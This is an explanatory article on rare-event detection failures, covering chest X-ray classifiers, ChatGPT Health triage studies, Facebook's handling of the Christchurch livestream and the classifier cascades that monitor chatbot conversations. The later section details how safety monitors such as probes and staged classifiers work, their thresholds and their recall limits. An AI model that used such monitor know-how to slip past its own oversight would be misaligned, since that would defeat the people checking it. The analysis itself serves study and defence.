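Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues found the same problem in established pneumothorax models trained on public data, which were strongly biased by chest tubes, according to a summary by the European Society of Radiology (ESR). Training on images in which experts had marked the exact location of the disease reduced the bias.

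Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* that a commercial system from the Australian company Annalise avoided this problem. The company had trained the system to recognise 124 findings, including drains. On 2,557 chest X-ray studies, its AUROC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and it was not meaningfully worse on cases without a drain. Several of the researchers worked for the company, and the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so this is not independent proof, although Oakden-Rayner was also a co-author. The largest drop, though still within the study's margin, was for patients who were not upright, the only group tested without its own training label. This supports the idea that separate labels helped, but pneumothorax is also harder to see in such patients, so the missing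 label may not fully explain the drop.

### Why weighting by label does not help

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 training X-rays show a collapsed lung, and 800 of those also show the chest drain used to treat it. Reweighting by label makes each of the 1,000 images count 99 times. Treated cases still outnumber untreated ones by four to one, so detecting the drain is just as useful to the classifier as before. Resampling by label also preserves this ratio.

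Logit adjustment after training adds the same 4.6 points to every image's collapsed-lung score, relative to its healthy score. This changes how many images pass the threshold but not their order, so the AUROC for untreated patients stays at 0.77. A lower threshold would catch more untreated collapsed lungs but also cause many more false alarms. The harmful prior is the model's assumption about patients without a drain, and the label counts contain no information about it.

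If developers know which patients have drains, they can weight the groups separately or use GroupDRO, a method that trains a model to do well on its worst group. Other methods need fewer group labels and give extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues that such methods mostly assume somebody has already identified the groups, and that medically important groups often don't match anything in the patient records.

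### Searching for groups nobody has labelled

*Slice discovery* is the automated search for subsets on which a model does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version, in which they clustered pneumothorax images by the model's internal features and compared the clusters' error rates. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A doctor comparing the two clusters might well have spotted the difference. On MURA the same method found almost nothing, because the clusters had nearly the same mix of hardware and joint disease.

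Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a more elaborate method with three steps.

Domino first converts each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. It does this with a separate model trained on images paired with text, so an X-ray and a phrase describing it get similar embeddings.

It then clusters the images with a statistical model that combines each image's embedding, its correct label and the classifier's prediction. Images fall in the same cluster if they look alike and have similar labels and predictions, such as missed collapsed lungs of similar appearance. A setting controls how much weight errors get relative to appearance.

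Domino describes a cluster by averaging its embeddings and subtracting the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. The difference represents what is distinctive about the cluster. Domino compares it with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest match.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings they built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known slice of the data on which a model did badly. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in no more than 23%. For photographs, Domino's first-choice phrase was the slice's correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

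Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the slices known to exist. It also did worse than a very simple method on photographs where a model had come to rely, as with chest drains, on something that merely accompanied the target. The simple method sorted the images by type of error, with misses in one group and false alarms in another, which is roughly what the radiologist had done with CXR14.

Rare dangers are even harder to find. Domino needs labelled examples of the failure, and even the rare slices in its tests made up 1% to 10% of their class. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

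Researchers are still looking for ways to find failures that clustering misses. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a paradox in methods that cluster a classifier's own features. Training teaches a network to ignore differences that don't matter for its task, such as how a machine produced the image. If those differences still cause errors, the features may contain little information about them. Domino's results are consistent with this. On photographs, the classifier's own features were nearly 15 percentage points less precise at recovering slices than embeddings from other models. The 2026 paper instead analyzes the spectrum of the image itself, meaning its mix of coarse and fine detail.

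### ChatGPT Health's triage advice

Language models may also learn a prior about how serious symptoms usually are, because nobody fully controls the mix of topics in their training text. *Triage* means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and *under-triage* means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York began testing it.

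*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, tested ChatGPT Health on 30 medical scenarios. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added objective data such as laboratory results. The team varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 16 variants of each version and 960 responses in all. Three doctors used clinical guidelines to set the correct advice. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and could not ask questions.

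The table shows the scenarios with a single correct answer, along with four textbook emergencies that the team added later.

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 128 | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department | 2 | 64 | 51.6% | – |
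| Emergency department, textbook cases | 4 | 128 | 0% | – |

The widely reported figure that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from 33 responses to two scenarios. Twenty-eight were about a patient with a worsening asthma attack, and five were about a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health sent every patient with a stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis or torn aorta to the emergency department.

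The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In one version of the case, the patient also had low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs, then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version with laboratory results. ChatGPT Health described some of the normal values as reassuring, even though the abnormal ones met the criteria for an emergency. Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, told OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the trouble came in more complicated cases with an "element of time".

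The team also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line message when patients mentioned suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the message appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Tests of six more scenarios showed no consistent link between normal results and a missing message. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni describes the alerts as inverted relative to risk. The totals support only the weaker claim that the message was unreliable whether or not the patient had identified a method. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had and in 25 of 128 when the patient had not.

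### OpenAI's reply and a replication

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of the product's "performance in real-world scenarios." The company told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while it worked on safety.

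There is good evidence that the test format affects measured rates of under-triage. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the study's 60 basic cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not have access to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models had to choose a letter for the same rewritten cases.

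Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was only one level too low. A typical one advised the patient with suspected ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they could not take one. This is much safer than advice to "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", but both receive the same score. A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed that the asthma patient definitely needed the emergency department.

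The replication therefore weakens the 52% figure considerably, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health triages safely. The original prompt, which forced models to answer with a letter, produced relatively few errors in the other models, so the format alone cannot explain why ChatGPT Health failed so often. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran only the basic version of each case, on which ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency in four. They recommend a test with scripted patient answers, so that a model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. Such a test would address OpenAI's objection directly.

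More recent models may do better on breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The cases and scoring were different, so the numbers do not measure progress since January.

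### Does a learned base rate explain the errors?

A peer reviewer proposed the base-rate explanation, writing that the errors probably reflected training data with few cases at the clinical extremes. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept this as a possibility in the published correspondence, and in their revised text they describe the pattern as only "potentially" due to the training data.

ChatGPT Health sent nearly two-thirds of the patients who needed no care to a doctor. In scenarios with a single correct answer, its advice was too urgent 119 times and not urgent enough 43 times. A simple prior that most symptoms are harmless does not fit these results, because it would push advice towards staying at home.

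A prior centred on moderately urgent problems fits better, because it would pull both extremes towards the middle. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern, because a case in the middle can be misjudged in two directions and a case at either end in only one. But several other explanations could account for it. For example, a cautious adviser who cannot examine the patient may reasonably suggest an appointment, and without objective data ChatGPT Health did so for 95% of the patients who could have stayed at home. The perfect score on textbook emergencies doesn't show which explanation is right. Strong evidence of a stroke, such as a drooping face, can overcome a prior, but strokes may also be common in medical writing.

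Another possibility is that the error arises when the model converts its assessment into a letter. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models on the 60 cases. When the models chose a letter, none of the medical features the researchers had identified was among the 20 most active features in any of the 180 case-model combinations. But the same was true at the corresponding point in free-text answers, so this cannot by itself explain why the two formats give different results. ChatGPT Health also may not work the same way as these models.

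The triage data are consistent with a base-rate explanation but don't favor it over other explanations. Nobody measured how often each kind of case appeared in the training data, and two emergency scenarios are too few to show whether errors are more common in rarer cases. The X-ray evidence is stronger because the researchers could count the drains and compare the groups.

Researchers could test the idea on a chatbot by keeping the symptoms fixed and changing only the stated setting, for example from a routine check-up to an emergency department's waiting room. A system that uses base rates sensibly should recommend emergency care more often in the waiting room, especially for borderline cases. With an open model, researchers could also train copies on the same cases in different proportions. If the copy trained on more emergencies gave more urgent advice on the asthma case, that would be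 direct evidence of a learned prior.

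## Facebook's video classifiers and the Christchurch attack

A shortage of dangerous training examples is only one possible explanation for ChatGPT Health's errors, but Facebook gave such a shortage as a reason its software failed to flag the livestream of the Christchurch attack. On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live.

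Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, gave the company's account the following week in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The 17-minute broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and none of those viewers reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, after about 4,000 views.

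Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the attack video in the first 24 hours, according to Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them, or about 80%, before they appeared on the site.

### Why the video looked harmless

Rosen wrote that a classifier needs many thousands of examples of what it is meant to detect. Facebook had enough examples of nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence, but few of this kind of attack because such attacks are rare. Rosen also wrote that it is difficult to distinguish footage of such attacks from harmless videos that look similar, such as livestreamed games.

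Facebook's *Combating Hate and Extremism* (2019) identified the gap more specifically as being in first-person footage of real violence. The gunman wore a camera on his helmet, so his video had the same point of view as many shooting games, in which the player sees through the eyes of someone holding a gun and moving through a building.

The two problems make each other worse. As with the X-ray classifiers, training builds the frequency of each class into the scores. If the training data contains this viewpoint thousands of times in games and almost never in real attacks, the model can also learn that the viewpoint suggests a video is harmless. The gun in the frame then has a likelihood ratio below 1 in Bayes' theorem, so it lowers the estimated probability of danger. With real examples, the model would learn to rely on other features, such as a game's on-screen score or artificial-looking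 surfaces.

Facebook has not published the mix of videos it used for training, so this mechanism is an inference, though some internal documents support it. Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* reports that a June 2019 review, disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen, found that the broadcast had scored relatively low on the classifier for graphic violence. Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) describes other internal documents in which the software had labelled mass shooters' livestreams as paintball games or a trip through a carwash. Mistaking a shooting for paintball is the kind of error this mechanism would produce. A carwash looks nothing like a shooting, so some of the errors probably came from generally poor recognition.

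Facebook's procedure for handling users' reports also had a gap. Facebook accelerated its review of reports about live videos. In 2018 it extended this to videos that had recently been live, but only when the user reported a suicide. That was a sensible place to start, since Facebook had been concentrating on suicide prevention. But the first reports about the Christchurch video gave other reasons, so they did not qualify. The rule did not involve machine learning, and anyone who read it with a shooting in mind could have spotted the problem.

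### Matching copies of a known video

Blocking copies is a different task from recognising a new attack. To block copies, platforms use a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from a file and used to identify it. For images and video, they generally use a type of hash that changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. The software compares each upload's hash with the hashes of banned files and blocks the upload if any of them is close enough.

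Hash matching does not have to recognise violence, and it needs only one example, whereas a classifier needs thousands. But somebody must first identify that example, and during the live broadcast the list of hashes had no entry for the video.

This difference helps explain why Facebook's published results looked so good. In September 2019 the company reported that it had removed more than 26 million pieces of content related to groups such as ISIS and al-Qaeda in two years, 99% of them before anyone reported them. It used both classifiers and matching, which works well on official propaganda that supporters post repeatedly. The 99% is a share of what Facebook removed, so it leaves out everything that neither the software nor any user found. For hate speech, the equivalent figure was 98%, but employees who had people check samples of posts estimated that the posts removed automatically accounted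 for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. The same team put the figure for violence and incitement at 0.6%, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. These estimates cover all kinds of posts, so they do not give the recall for live video, but they show that a figure like 99% can be far higher than recall.

Many copies of the Christchurch video escaped matching because they no longer looked enough like the original. Some people filmed a television or recorded their computer screen, websites re-cut the footage, and other people edited it deliberately to get past the filter. Each change moves the copy's hash further from the listed hash. A platform can loosen its matching threshold, but it will then block more unrelated videos.

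Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. It added a system that matched the soundtrack, which could identify a copy even when the picture had changed too much for visual matching. But a year later, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified eight versions that were still on Facebook and had apparently been there since shortly after the attack.

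### How costly would false alarms have been?

Rosen argued that if the software flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers could miss an important real-world video. Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day, so even a small false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms.

The argument is sound, but a rough calculation suggests that Facebook could have handled the extra reviewing. Suppose there were 2 million broadcasts a day and a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of them. Reviewers would face 2,000 false alarms a day, or 730,000 a year, to catch perhaps one or two attacks like Christchurch. At one minute each, the work would take about 12,000 hours a year, or roughly seven full-time jobs. Covering every hour of the day and every language would take more people, but Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers.

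Reviewers' attention is a more serious problem than cost. Someone who checks several hundred thousand harmless videos for each real attack may dismiss the attack as another video game, just as people in the driving experiment missed most of the sudden hazards when they were rare. But the same detector would also find other shootings, which would make real alarms more common.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alarm does. If the software cuts off a broadcast automatically, a mistake could silence someone who is filming a protest or a police shooting. If it only moves the video up a reviewer's queue, a mistake wastes a minute of the reviewer's time. Facebook already used software to prioritise live videos that might show suicide or other harm, so it had an option between automatic removal and doing nothing.

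Critics thought Facebook had promised more than its software could do. In *Facebook’s Much-Touted Improvements to Remove Extremist Content Fail*, the Counter Extremism Project, a group that campaigns against extremist content, quoted its adviser Hany Farid, a computer scientist, as saying that the company's AI "failed when it counted most". The group also objected to Facebook's emphasis on the lack of user reports, because the software was supposed to find such videos without them. This is a fair criticism of the live broadcast. The group's claim that Facebook failed to remove about 300,000 copies is weaker, because Facebook said it did remove that number after they were posted.

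There is some evidence that Facebook's managers gave false alarms too much weight. Company insiders told the Wall Street Journal that leadership worried more about removing too many posts than too few, so engineers tended to train models to avoid false alarms. Ars Technica reports that in an internal survey, users around the world ranked wrongful removals as the least of their concerns. But the survey was about posts in general, and people who have never lost a post may underrate the harm of losing one.

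Rosen also rejected a broadcast delay like those some television stations use, arguing that there were too many broadcasts for it to help and that it would slow down users' reports. A delay helps only if a person or a classifier spots the violence before the delay ends. At Christchurch no user reported the broadcast and the classifier gave it a low score, so a short delay would only have postponed it.

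### Staged footage as training data

Facebook needed more examples than real attacks had supplied, so it asked police and government officials in the United States and Britain for camera footage from firearms training. London's Metropolitan Police agreed to put body cameras on its firearms officers during exercises, which covered terrorist attacks and hostage situations on land, on public transport and on water. According to Fire Safety Matters, the force also planned to give the footage to the Home Office, the British interior ministry, for other technology companies to use.

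The internal review describes a wider collection that also included recreational shooting, simulations and military videos. Facebook used it to build a detector for first-person shootings and to improve an existing tool. Before the attack, its systems could detect violence only after five minutes of broadcast. Afterwards they could flag a livestreamed shooting in about 12 seconds.

That is a large gain in speed, but Facebook had very few real attacks on which to measure recall, the share of attacks the detector would catch. Staged footage may also differ from real attacks in ways that affect what a model learns. Police officers on an exercise move as they have been trained to, often among uniformed colleagues, and nobody is hurt. A model could learn to recognise a training range rather than an attack, as the X-ray model learned to recognise a chest drain. Facebook's aim of detecting real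 violence without flagging films and games requires a varied set of both dangerous and harmless first-person videos.

Facebook could also have tested its classifier on recordings of police exercises before the attack, and low scores would have revealed the gap. It had reason to do so because in 2016 a man in France who had killed two police officers used Facebook Live to justify the killings while holding a child hostage. Staff could also have reported a staged recording as violence shortly after it ended and timed how long a reviewer took to open it.

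### New rules for going live

In May 2019, Facebook introduced a "one strike" rule that bars anyone who breaks one of its most serious policies from using Live for a set period, such as 30 days (Rosen, 2019, *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research*). Previously, Facebook had usually removed the offending post and blocked only people who kept breaking the rules. The new rule in effect assigns a higher base rate of danger to people with a record of serious violations. This is reasonable, but it cannot stop an attacker who has no record.

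Facebook also let viewers report violence or terrorism on a live video with one click instead of several. This helps only if a viewer is willing to report the video. Attackers often send the link to people who may sympathise with them, and these viewers are the least likely to report it.

### The attacks that followed

Later attackers used other services as well as Facebook, so their broadcasts test the industry's response more than Facebook's new detector.

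| Attack | Service | Live audience | Time before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Facebook | Fewer than 200 views | At least 29 minutes from the start of the broadcast |
| Halle, Germany, October 2019 | Twitch | 5 viewers | 35 minutes live, then 30 minutes as a recording |
| Buffalo, New York, May 2022 | Twitch | 28 viewers or fewer | Less than 2 minutes from the start of the shooting |

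The Halle gunman used Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service, to broadcast his attack on a synagogue and a kebab shop. The Washington Times (2019) reports that Twitch automatically saved a recording, which about 2,200 people watched before the company took it down. According to DW, the gunman had opened his account two months earlier and used it only once before, so there was probably no earlier violation to trigger a rule like Facebook's one-strike policy.

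When a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, Twitch took down the livestream much faster than Facebook had taken down the Christchurch video. Fortune (2022) contrasts Twitch's two minutes with Facebook's 17 in 2019. That understates Facebook's delay, because 17 minutes was only the length of the Christchurch broadcast, and the video stayed up for at least 12 minutes more. However, the comparison also favors Twitch by counting its time from the first shots and Facebook's from the start of the broadcast.

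The Buffalo attack also doesn't show that software can now recognise an attack, because Twitch uses both automated detection and user reports and has not disclosed which one caught the video. Megan Squire of the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks US extremist groups, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that a viewer had probably flagged it. If she is right, Twitch did better than Facebook because someone reported the attack and Twitch's moderators acted quickly.

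Even a very fast removal left time for someone to copy the footage, and millions of people eventually saw it. According to BuzzFeed News, New York's governor and attorney general concluded that "two minutes is still too much".

In a third attack, in September 2022, a man killed four people in Memphis, Tennessee, and broadcast part of it on Facebook Live. Published accounts focus on copies of the video, so they are not good evidence of how quickly the new detector worked. Gizmodo had earlier listed two shootings on Live that Facebook's systems failed to flag after the changes it made in response to Christchurch. Those shootings may not have been filmed from the shooter's viewpoint, in which case a detector for first-person footage would not have covered them.

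### Industry incident protocols

After Christchurch, technology companies agreed on protocols for sharing hashes during an attack. The main one belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry-founded body with 19 member companies in 2022. It takes effect when an attacker has livestreamed an attack, the footage shows murder or attempted murder, and copies are spreading or seem certain to spread. These conditions keep false alarms low, but they also mean the protocol cannot help with first detection.

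Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a review by the British communications regulator, found that GIFCT activated the protocol about two hours after the Buffalo shooting. Over the next 25.5 hours, members added hashes for about 870 items, including 130 videos. Smaller sites outside the group had no access to those hashes, and users of the large platforms posted links to those sites. Within five days, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that alerts platforms to terrorist material, found 105 distinct copies of the video and the gunman's manifesto on 26 platforms.

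Some experts told Ofcom that the shared hashes had greatly reduced the spread of attack footage on member platforms since 2019. Ofcom was more doubtful. GIFCT activated the same protocol after the Buffalo and Memphis attacks, but the Buffalo footage spread far more. Ofcom attributed the difference mainly to the Buffalo gunman's ideology and a small group of committed followers. Two attacks are too few to separate the effect of the hashes from the effects of ideology and followers, and the Buffalo video might have spread even further without the hashes.

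## Classifiers that watch AI chatbots for rare dangerous conversations

A conversation with a chatbot usually has no witness who could report it, unlike a livestream, although nobody reported the Christchurch broadcast until it was over. If a user tells a chatbot about a plan to kill someone, the company finds out only if its own software picks that conversation out of millions of harmless ones.

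### Two classifiers and a human reviewer

AI companies typically check conversations in stages, an arrangement called a *cascade*. A classifier that needs little computing power checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one that needs more. For some kinds of danger, human reviewers then read what the software has flagged. Each stage has its own threshold, which depends partly on the harm false alarms do at that stage. At the first stage they waste computing power, and later they waste reviewers' time or block answers to innocent users.

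Anthropic uses a cascade of classifiers to stop its chatbot, Claude, from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version in which the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and sent it roughly 10% of traffic. The first classifier only escalated exchanges and never refused them, so the team could set a low threshold that caught the vast majority of attacks in the team's own test sets. The second needed a much higher threshold because users would notice its mistakes, so the team set it to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations when run on its own.

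The final version starts with a *linear probe*, a tiny classifier that reuses numbers the chatbot computes while writing its answer. In a trial on live traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's previous generation. Its false-alarm rate can be at most slightly above 0.05%, because nearly all traffic is harmless. It needed a fortieth of the computing power of a single strong classifier that reads everything.

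Google DeepMind's version, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), sets two thresholds on the probe's score and sends the uncertain cases between them to a larger language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the larger model, which takes more computing power.

A filter with a low average false-alarm rate can still have a high rate for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on Anthropic's earlier system, reports false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% in a harder one. A research chemist might have run into the filter often while most users never saw it. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors without catching fewer attacks, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

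When the danger is violence, people make the final decisions. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools flag conversations or accounts, and trained reviewers read them in context. The reviewers can dismiss a case, escalate it for deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

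### The first stage limits the rest

Each stage of a cascade sees only what the previous one passed on. For three stages,

overall recall = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

where each r is the share of the dangerous conversations reaching a stage that it handles correctly. None of these shares can exceed 1, so overall recall cannot exceed r₁, the recall of the first stage. Suppose the cheap classifier catches 90% of dangerous conversations, the stronger one keeps 95% of those and reviewers act on 90% of what they receive. Overall recall is then 77%. Flawless reviewers and a flawless second classifier would raise it to 90% and no further.

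False alarms shrink in the same way, which makes cascades attractive. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) gives an example with ten stages, each of which keeps 95% of the targets and 52% of everything else. After all ten, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.14%, but recall also falls to about 60%.

The first stage therefore needs very high recall, which developers can measure only on the dangers they have examples of. They must also decide how much of a conversation to give it. OpenAI says a message may seem harmless on its own but be part of a worrying pattern, sometimes spread over several conversations. A classifier that scored each message separately would discard that pattern, much as Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. OpenAI reports that it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise such patterns.

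Thresholds can also be wrong. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

### How often ChatGPT users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress. The table's last two columns give the share of acceptable responses on OpenAI's own tests before and after an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

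| Sign | Users in a week | Messages | Acceptable before | Acceptable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. Some people appear in more than one row.

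These shares are small, but 0.15% of every 100 million weekly users is 150,000 people. ChatGPT users in a suicidal crisis are rare but far more common than users planning a mass shooting, so a detector for suicidal crises has many more real examples to learn from.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a lot when events are this rare. Suppose 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector has 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The detector will flag about 0.018% of messages, nearly double the true share. If the false-alarm rate rises to 0.02%, the flagged share rises to 0.028%, although nothing about the users has changed. OpenAI called its figures initial estimates that might change materially, and it does not appear to have published newer ones.

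Because live examples are scarce, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations selected as likely to draw a bad response, using more than 1,000 for each row of the table. This is a sensible way to compare two models, but, as OpenAI says, it does not give the error rate for ordinary users. Clinicians also judged responses to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from an older model, GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so any error rate depends partly on who is marking.

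The tests don't measure detection either. They measure how well the chatbot responds in conversations that somebody already knows are difficult. OpenAI estimated that bad responses in live traffic had fallen by 65% to 80%, but that estimate presumably covers only conversations its detectors had found. If ChatGPT tends to respond worst when the signs of distress are hard to recognise, the detectors may well have missed many of the worst conversations.

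### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to a secondary school, where she killed five children, a teacher and then herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

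OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the chats described gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by the US law firm Edelson that cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

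OpenAI's policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Two weeks after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, its head of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning (O'Leary, 2026).

The classifier flagged this account and people read the chats, so a better classifier would not have changed the outcome. The failure was in the final decision or the rule behind it.

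If a missed school shooting is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police inquiry, the rule for acting implies that OpenAI should refer a case once the probability of an attack exceeds about 1 in 10,000. The word "imminent" adds a condition that is not part of this calculation. Read literally, it works like a suppression rule, because it rules out referring someone who will probably attack in eight months, however strong the evidence.

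There are decent reasons for such a condition. Police can do more about a plan for tomorrow than about a violent fantasy with no date, and most people who write about shootings never shoot anyone. The decision is also easy to condemn in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many of the similar accounts it banned belonged to people who went on to hurt nobody, so outsiders cannot work out how many needless referrals a looser rule would have produced. It is also unclear whether a police visit in June would have stopped an attack the following February.

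OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who come back also failed to catch the shooter's second account, which the company found only after her name became public. Nothing published so far establishes what she wrote there, so it may or may not have contained a clearer warning. The account does show a weakness in banning people without telling anyone, because the ban closes the account that reviewers are watching while the person can carry on somewhere else.

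### What OpenAI and Canadian governments changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. A conversation does not have to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to identify a possible risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

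The letter dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so some of it may have come before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have found this account in time by applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary does not mention any such review. A company that relaxes a threshold can easily forget to recheck the cases it rejected under the old one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. In September 2026 the province sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian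 Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)).

The federal government introduced its own bill in June. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), also called the Safe Social Media Act, would give chatbot operators a duty to act responsibly, which includes measures to ensure intervention in a crisis. They would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting crises, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* explains that the bill would require operators to publish their policies and internal statistics, but not to report anyone. A new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, and penalties could reach 5% of global revenue, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social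 media platforms*.

The bill therefore deals more directly with the decision than with detection. One of its clauses is headed "Proactive search of content not required". Publishing the thresholds would at least let outsiders argue about a word like "imminent" before an attack instead of afterwards.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety group in Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). Geist objects in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations. The responsible minister, Marc Miller, defended the bill before the House heritage committee in late November and cited Tumbler Ridge (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

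### Privacy and over-reporting

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and some would stop if they thought the police might read them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. That policy is defensible even if the only aim is to save lives, because a user who hides suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT won't be shown a crisis line number, and an unexpected visit from armed officers can make a mental health crisis worse.

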